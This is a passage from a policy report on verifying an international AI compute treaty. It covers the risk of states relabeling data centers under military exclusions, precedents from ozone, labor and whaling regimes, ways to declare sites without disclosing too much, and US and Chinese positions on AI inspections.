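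A steady total can also hide increases and decreases that cancel out. TEAP reports that China cut its use of methyl bromide on wooden packaging from about 300 tonnes a year to 2 tonnes in 2023 by treating the wood with heat. Another fumigant replaces some 2,000 tonnes of methyl bromide a year on ships carrying New Zealand logs to China. The world total barely changed, so other exempt uses may have grown. Growth in trade could explain this. NAPPO, the regional plant protection organization for North America, points out that agricultural trade expanded over the same period, so exempt use per unit of trade may have fallen.

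The best candidate for relabeling is the American classification of soil fumigation before planting nursery crops as quarantine use. No other party classifies it this way. The others treated it as a controlled use and phased it out. In 2009 the American classification covered up to 1,476 tonnes, roughly 15% of the world's exempt use but only 2.4% of the amount that the parties phased out. The argument for the classification is that official rules require nurseries to ship plants free of certain pests. The United States also reported the practice, so the dispute is about whether it counts as quarantine use, not whether the United States lied about what growers did with the gas.

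Review has not settled that dispute. By 2009, the parties had asked the panel to review quarantine and pre-shipment uses (UNEP 2009). TEAP's presentation *Progress of work and emerging issues* (2025) still lists the technical justification for treating soil fumigation as quarantine among the matters to discuss. American nursery use seems to have declined in the meantime, but the panel has no accurate figures for it.

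The vague boundary between the exemption's two categories, quarantine and pre-shipment, has also caused trouble. By the panel's 2025 estimate, pre-shipment treatments make up about 35% of exempt use, and alternatives exist for most of them. Many parties still confuse the two categories, and in its 2026 report the panel suggests that they consider limiting the exemption to quarantine. The equivalent for AI would be an exclusion for "military and related" computing in which "related" gradually came to cover most of the chips.

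The reported totals are not fully reliable. In November 2025 the panel said that exempt use had risen by about 2,000 tonnes in 2024, or 25%, to around 10,000 tonnes. Six months later it put the 2024 figure at about 8,000 tonnes. The difference is larger than all American nursery use in 2009. The 2026 report does not reconcile the two numbers, though it says that some parties' data have been hard to understand and had to be checked for errors.

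Scientists can at least compare the reports with the atmosphere, where the concentration of methyl bromide has been roughly flat since 2019. Exempt uses account for an estimated 6,000 to 7,000 tonnes of emissions a year. TEAP also cites research from China that found 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes of unexplained emissions a year, and surveys that found the gas in sectors where no exemption or approval covers it. If those findings are right, users who did not report may be a bigger problem than users who applied the word "quarantine" too broadly. Because a 100-megawatt data center cannot be hidden, its owner has more reason to use a false label than a fumigator who can hide a few gas cylinders.

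### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees has to set up a fuller works council, share profits with its staff and follow stricter procedures for large layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found that more than twice as many reported 49 employees as reported 50. It estimated that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labor would, and that they cost the economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely.

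These estimates assume that the firms really stayed small, but some may have just under-reported their workforce. The clustering is strongest in tax records, where each firm states its own number of employees. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) compared these with payroll records, which list workers individually, and found a much weaker break at 50. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) argue that under-reporting explains much of the cluster. If they are right, the rules do less economic damage than the first study implied, but firms evade them more.

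A mismatch between two records does not prove that a firm lied, because the sources treat part-time and temporary workers differently and count them at different dates, and the labor laws have used several definitions of size. A firm can also stay at 49 honestly by offering overtime or hiring contractors. Economists have not agreed on how much of the cluster comes from false reporting.

A compute allowance would create the same ambiguity. If a state with an allowance of 790 chips declares 780, it may have kept its purchases within the limit, as the treaty intends, or it may have left some chips off the declaration. The French studies could distinguish between these explanations only because firms had completed a second set of records for another reason. For chips, the sales records behind the chip balance would serve as the second set, provided that the treaty counted chips the same way those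 records do.

One clear advantage of numerical thresholds over purpose-based exemptions is that they tend to keep evasion small. A firm with 52 employees can plausibly report 49, but a firm with 500 cannot, so most evasion happens close to the threshold. A false claim of purpose can cover activity of any size. For example, Article VIII of the whaling convention set no limit on how many whales a country could kill under its scientific research exemption.

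France relaxed its threshold in 2019, so many duties now apply only once a firm has had at least 50 employees for five years in a row. That delay would be too long for an AI treaty, but the treaty's duties could increase in steps, so that a few extra chips never moved a site from fully closed to fully open.

### Why the record transfers only in part

France has thousands of firms close to the threshold, enough for a cluster to stand out, but the world has few very large AI sites. Suppose five sites had capacities just below a treaty limit and two had capacities just above it. If each of the seven were equally likely to fall on either side, there would be about a 23% chance that at least five would fall below the limit. Inspectors could not infer evasion from that pattern.

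Abuse of an exemption could also do more harm under an AI treaty. One season of doubtful whaling or a year of nursery fumigation does limited harm, and other governments can protest while it continues. A treaty could still protect the ozone layer if 2% of the uses it exempted were abusive, but the same rate of abuse might defeat a cap on AI training, because one hidden training run can be enough.

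Finally, the activities that the older regimes cover are largely visible. Observers can watch a whaling fleet, scientists can sample the air, and employees know how many colleagues they have. Outsiders have very little comparable evidence about a closed AI site. Some abuse of the older exemptions surely went unnoticed too, so the known cases are a poor guide to how much abuse secrecy would allow.

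### Measuring relabeling in AI

The most direct evidence would come from a law that required data centers to report large training runs but exempted military sites. Researchers could record how owners classified each large site before legislators published the bill, and then see which sites became military after the law passed. They would have to start that early because owners could reclassify a site as soon as they expected the exemption.

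Military designations could rise because armies are buying more AI, so a rise alone would not show that operators were using the label to avoid the law. Researchers would need to compare the sites the law covers with similar sites that had nothing to gain from the label, such as those just below the law's size threshold. Suppose that 16 of 200 sites above the threshold are redesignated as military within a year, compared with 4 of 200 below it. Growing military demand might explain four redesignations in each group, but the other 12 above the threshold would need another explanation. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. With only 20 sites in each group, two redesignations above the threshold and none below would be weak evidence, because chance would produce that split about a quarter of the time.

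When the numbers are small, the details of each change would help. Relabeling would be a more likely explanation if a company signed its defense contract just before the law took effect and the site's chips, staff and power use stayed the same. If legislators repealed the exemption, researchers could also check which sites became commercial again. Relabeled sites might do so quickly, while sites doing real military work would have no reason to give it up.

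Later inspections could measure the rate of abuse directly. A treaty body could check the sealed records of randomly chosen expired exclusions, so that the results would not depend on which sites had already aroused suspicion. If perfectly reliable checks of 20 such sites found no relabeling, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. About 60 clean results would lower that upper limit to 5%, but it could take many years for that many exclusions to expire.

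## What declared exclusions would reveal, and what states might accept

Nobody can measure how often states abuse an exclusion until they join the treaty, and the main powers may refuse a test that makes them reveal too much. How much a declaration would reveal depends on what the declaring state's rivals already know.

### What outsiders can already see

Satellite images show a data center's buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substation. Analysts can use these to estimate its power supply, which sets an upper limit on the number of chips inside. Local permits often list the backup generators, and some power contracts are public. Epoch AI combines such sources in a database of the largest sites. At its launch in November 2025, the database covered roughly 15% of the AI computing that chip makers had delivered worldwide, and most of its sites were American. The coverage has probably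 grown since.

Koopmanschap and Barten's count covers about 78% of the leading AI chips, but it traces them to owners rather than buildings, so it does not show which of a cloud company's sites an army rents. Governments have informants, intercepted messages and better satellites than the public has, so a rival state probably knows a good deal more than these figures show.

Large data centers are hard to hide, even for intelligence agencies. In 2012 journalists reported the location of the National Security Agency's new data center in Utah and its power supply of about 65 megawatts. At the ratio used earlier, that much power could support up to 65,000 H100-equivalents, though the agency built the site before such chips existed and outsiders do not know what it holds now.

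Some governments publish the capacity of sensitive machines. The Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, lists El Capitan's measured speed. Chinese centers have largely stopped submitting their best machines to it, which many analysts attribute to American sanctions against the centers.

### What a list would add

A rival would learn almost nothing new from a declaration of the Utah site's location and purpose, but an exact chip count would be valuable. For an intelligence cluster in an ordinary commercial building, the military role is the main secret, because anyone can estimate the building's size.

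Revealing that a data center does military work could make it a target. Suppose a country has 40 similar data centers, three of which do military work, and an enemy can destroy three. If the enemy chooses at random, it has about a 21% chance of hitting at least one military site. With a list of the military sites, it can hit all three. A major power may have identified the sites already, so a public list would help weaker enemies most.

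Repeated declarations reveal more than a single one. If a ministry's count rises from 20,000 chips to 60,000 in six months, a rival learns that the army is expanding its use of AI and how quickly it can obtain hardware. Annual reports would show these changes in less detail, but would leave the treaty body with older figures when it looked for missing chips.

The eligibility test also affects how much a list of exclusions reveals. Under a self-judging exclusion, an entry shows only that the government wants the site closed, and the government can add commercial sites as decoys. The stricter exclusive-purpose test better prevents relabeling, but it makes the list more useful to an attacker because every honestly declared site is a military one.

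### Ways to disclose less

Suppose a state has six closed sites with 10,000 chips each but declares only five, with 50,000 chips in total. Rivals have a 70% chance of finding any given site by satellite or other means. The table compares what they could do with four kinds of declaration.

| Form of declaration | What rivals learn about the five lawful sites | Chance of exposing the sixth |
|---|---|---|
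| Full list sent to every party | Location and capacity of each | 70% |
| National total only | Their combined capacity | 12% |
| Sealed entries | Details of any site they challenge | Up to 70%, less if challenges are limited |
| Confidential filing with the treaty body | Nothing, unless the body leaks | Up to 70%, if rivals share what they know |

A national total protects secrets well and resembles the nuclear clause on military use, which requires a state to report the quantity of exempt material. But a government can claim that any closed site its rivals discover is part of the total. The rivals can prove the declaration false only by finding more than 50,000 chips. In this example, they would have to find all six sites, and the chance of that is 0.7^6, or about 12%. With a full list of sites, they would need to find only the one undeclared site.

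Sealed entries use the digital fingerprints described earlier. For each site, the state writes down the location, the capacity and a long random number, and gives the treaty body only a fingerprint of the entry. The random number prevents a rival from fingerprinting the details of every known data center and looking for a match. If another state later challenges a building, the owner's government must either reveal a matching entry, which proves that it declared the site in advance, or let inspectors in. Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed a similar scheme in 2019 for the possible disarmament of North Korea.

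Each mistaken challenge exposes a lawful secret site, so states would want to limit challenges. If rivals had found all six sites but could challenge only two a year, they would have a one-in-three chance of choosing the undeclared one in the first year. States may also be reluctant to accuse each other. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) notes that challenge inspections have tended to go unused when the violator has a powerful ally, and recommends automatic triggers based on unusual computing activity. An unexplained rise in a building's power use, for example, could require its government to open the entry without anyone making an accusation.

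Under confidential filing, the treaty body knows where the closed sites are, and a state can ask it whether a suspicious building is one of them. A state that asked about all 40 large data centers would learn the whole list, so the body would have to limit questions or require evidence. Rivals might not want to share evidence that could reveal how they obtained it. They would also have to trust the body's staff. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could not offer this confidentiality, because its technical body passes everything to Washington and Beijing.

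All four forms depend on states being able to look for undeclared sites. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 arms control treaties and found ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other national means of monitoring, and seven that forbid concealment. All 17 were in bilateral treaties. An AI treaty could adopt both rules, so that a state could close a building to inspectors but not disguise it.

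If a site's location is not secret, inspectors could stay outside. For thirteen years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors at a data center's gate could count the chips going in and out without seeing the work, but they would also see how quickly the ministry was expanding.

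### Daley's dilemma

Limited disclosure may not satisfy both sides. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that the problems of verification make one another worse. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see. Its rivals are then less sure that it is complying, and opponents of the treaty in those rival states use the doubt to demand stricter checks. Those checks would reveal more secrets, so the fear of espionage grows.

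Better technology can make this worse. Daley points out that software that can detect a forbidden training run can also extract other information from the same data. A series of harmless-looking reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. A government also has to consider what its rivals might learn from the stored data in ten years, with better tools.

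His historical example is the nuclear test ban negotiations of 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections most. An AI treaty could similarly regulate companies but not armies.

Supporters of declaration can reply that some facts provide a lot of assurance while revealing little that is secret. Examples are the location of the Utah data center and the serial numbers of new chips, which let inspectors trace hardware without learning what it does. Negotiators can ask for such facts first and leave out facts that reveal how an agency works, such as daily utilization.

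Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes a similar argument. It urges AI companies to publish more technical information and argues that the risks are manageable because leading companies in both countries probably already understand the industry-level figures. This is reasonable for commercial laboratories, but it does not cover a ministry's chip count, which may be secret.

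Negotiators could also agree in advance on how large a violation the treaty must detect. Suppose they require a 70% chance of detecting 10,000 undeclared chips within a year. If a critic then described a way to hide 500 chips, that would not show that the treaty fell short of the standard. But domestic opponents need not accept the standard. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty, so a determined minority could insist on a stricter one.

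Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. Monitoring equipment would separate the answer to whether a state is complying from everything else it picks up, and the inspected state could check what the equipment had collected, kept and passed on. He accepts that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state, and that it would slow the cycle but not end it.

His argument about stored data is the hardest to answer, because a government cannot withdraw a list once its rivals have copied it. This favors confidential filing or sealed entries over a full list, even though either alternative makes undeclared sites somewhat harder to expose.

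### What Washington and Beijing have said

Neither government appears to have accepted foreign inspections of its data centers, military or commercial. Their public commitments on AI concern the use of weapons, warnings about accidents and further talks.

The oldest commitment dates from November 2024, when the United States and China agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on it with an official dialogue about military AI. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a broader understanding that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

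The understanding does not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) Neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

Even a detailed, written promise to keep humans in control of military strikes would not give inspectors more access to data centers. A government could keep that promise while secretly training models of any size. To verify it, inspectors would need to see how commanders make decisions, which is quite different from counting chips. A government's willingness to make this promise is therefore poor evidence that it would accept limits on excluded sites.

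The September agreements are closer to the subject of an AI treaty. In New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Within a week, the White House announced an incident channel (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

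Through an incident channel, as in a declaration, a government tells a rival something about its own AI. But it sends a warning through the channel after something has gone wrong and can decide what to include, whereas a declaration covers sites where nothing has gone wrong and the treaty specifies its contents.

Trump's position on rules is unclear. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", but the next day he told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. He may object less to an agreement between two governments than to an international agency. A bilateral agreement would affect secrecy, because the parties inspected each other in 95% of the bilateral cases that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied. Chinese officials would then ask to enter American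 data centers, and neither state could file its list of exclusions with a neutral body.

Beijing has been more consistent in calling for cooperation. At Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that China also listed an AI dialogue among the formal results of the leaders' meeting in May, while Washington at first issued no parallel statement. But a government gives up little by supporting cooperation in general, and China has long been reluctant to disclose its military capabilities.

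China's position on nuclear weapons suggests how it might respond to a request for chip counts. Chinese officials have argued for decades that the countries with the largest arsenals should reduce them first. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) repeats the argument, calling three-way nuclear negotiations with the United States and Russia neither fair nor realistic at this stage. It also quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, who thinks Washington wants to manage AI risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. A Chinese negotiator who shared that view might see a declaration of capacity as a way to measure how far behind China was.

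Some researchers are more open to verification. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western authors, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three approaches, based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. They say that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing, and discussions with officials and industry. The paper shows that specialists from both countries can discuss inspections in public, but it does not commit either government.

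American opinion is divided too. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification would let both countries slow development without trusting each other. It reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI development. NIPP, an American defense think tank, considers it a mistake to apply arms control methods to AI, which it regards as a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapons. This is a serious objection to counting models or capabilities, but it is less persuasive against counting chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make.

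In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends a more modest course, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". A government that took this course could improve its own safeguards without deciding which sites to open.

### Why the same test affects them differently

Two states can sign the same text and give up very different things. Suppose state A has 5 million chips, including 100,000 military chips in separate buildings. State B has 1 million chips, including 100,000 military chips at shared sites that hold 300,000 chips in all. The table shows how many chips each state could exclude.

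| Rule | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Any defense work qualifies the whole site | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Exclusive purpose, applied to sites | 100,000 | None until it separates the work |
| Exclusive purpose, applied to clusters | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Allowance of 1% of national capacity | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Allowance of 7,900 chips for each state | 7,900 | 7,900 |

State A would object to the first rule because it lets B hide 200,000 commercial chips. State B would object to the second because B would have to move its military work or expose it. Applying the test to clusters gives both states the same result on paper, but inspectors in B would work much closer to military equipment. A would object to having to open 4.9 million commercial chips to foreign inspectors, who might learn its companies' most valuable methods.

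Under a site-level test, the Pentagon would have some of B's problems as well as A's. The United States resembles A in having far more AI computing, and China resembles B in having an official policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages its army and companies to share technology. But the American military and civilian sectors are also closely connected through cloud contracts, data centers on military land and models that serve both kinds of customer. Those ties are growing closer. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, the subject of an analysis published by Fudan University, reduces AI suppliers' freedom to interrupt their services during national security missions.

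A percentage allowance would preserve the larger state's lead. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. An equal allowance is easier to defend for AI, because a forbidden training run needs the same number of chips in every country, although the larger military would still have to open more of its sites.

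A state's position in the race also affects what it might accept. Daley argues that advance warning of a rival's training runs is attractive only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. If a small lead could become permanent, the leader would have little reason to accept monitoring, while the follower might welcome it. The US government believes it is ahead, so it may be the harder one to persuade.

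Export controls give China another reason for caution. If China declared the types and numbers of its chips, that would help American officials learn which restricted chips had reached China and how well Chinese replacements were doing. A treaty could forbid using the declared figures to enforce trade restrictions, but China could not check whether American officials complied.

The latest controls could also increase the number of sites that China might want to exclude from inspection. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) describes an American rule, in force since 19 November, that restricts Chinese companies' large-scale remote access to advanced chips abroad. Moonshot and Alibaba are among the developers that rely heavily on overseas data centers. The host governments decide whether inspectors can enter those centers, but if the developers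 move their training to China, Beijing could claim an exclusion for it. The rule may therefore give the United States a technological advantage but also leave it needing a stricter eligibility test.

### A trial exchange of totals

A trial exchange of declared totals would be better evidence of whether either government would accept inspections than another promise about human control, and it would not require a treaty. On the same day, each government would tell the other its total AI computing capacity and its capacity at sites it would want to close to inspectors, both rounded to the nearest 10,000 H100-equivalents. They would repeat the exchange six months later.

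Rounding could hide up to 5,000 chips, which would be too imprecise for a treaty with a limit of 10^25 FLOP but acceptable in a trial that sets no limits. Each government could compare the other's figures with its own intelligence estimates. If China declared 900,000 chips and American analysts expected between 800,000 and 1.1 million, the figure would be plausible. If China declared 300,000, the analysts would have to decide whether the declaration or their estimate was wrong.

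A government could report a false total in such a trial without consequence, so the figures would be more credible if the other side could check some of them. Each state could list ten commercial sites with their chip counts and let the other choose one to visit. They could also test sealed entries for unclassified sites, with the visiting state choosing which to open. Both exercises would bring foreign inspectors into a data center, which neither government has yet accepted, but they would not expose any military work.

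The nuclear test ban offers a precedent for testing before an agreement. Daley describes how the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and trying out methods that negotiators later built into the treaty. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. A useful trial would also need engineers on both sides, and defense officials with the authority to release a number. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that at a 2024 meeting on military AI in Geneva, American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials.

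The second figure would be a better test of willingness. A government could compile the first largely from company records, but for the second it would have to persuade its army and intelligence agencies to disclose their combined capacity to a rival. A government that refused to disclose even a rounded total would be unlikely to accept a treaty that required the location and chip count of each site.
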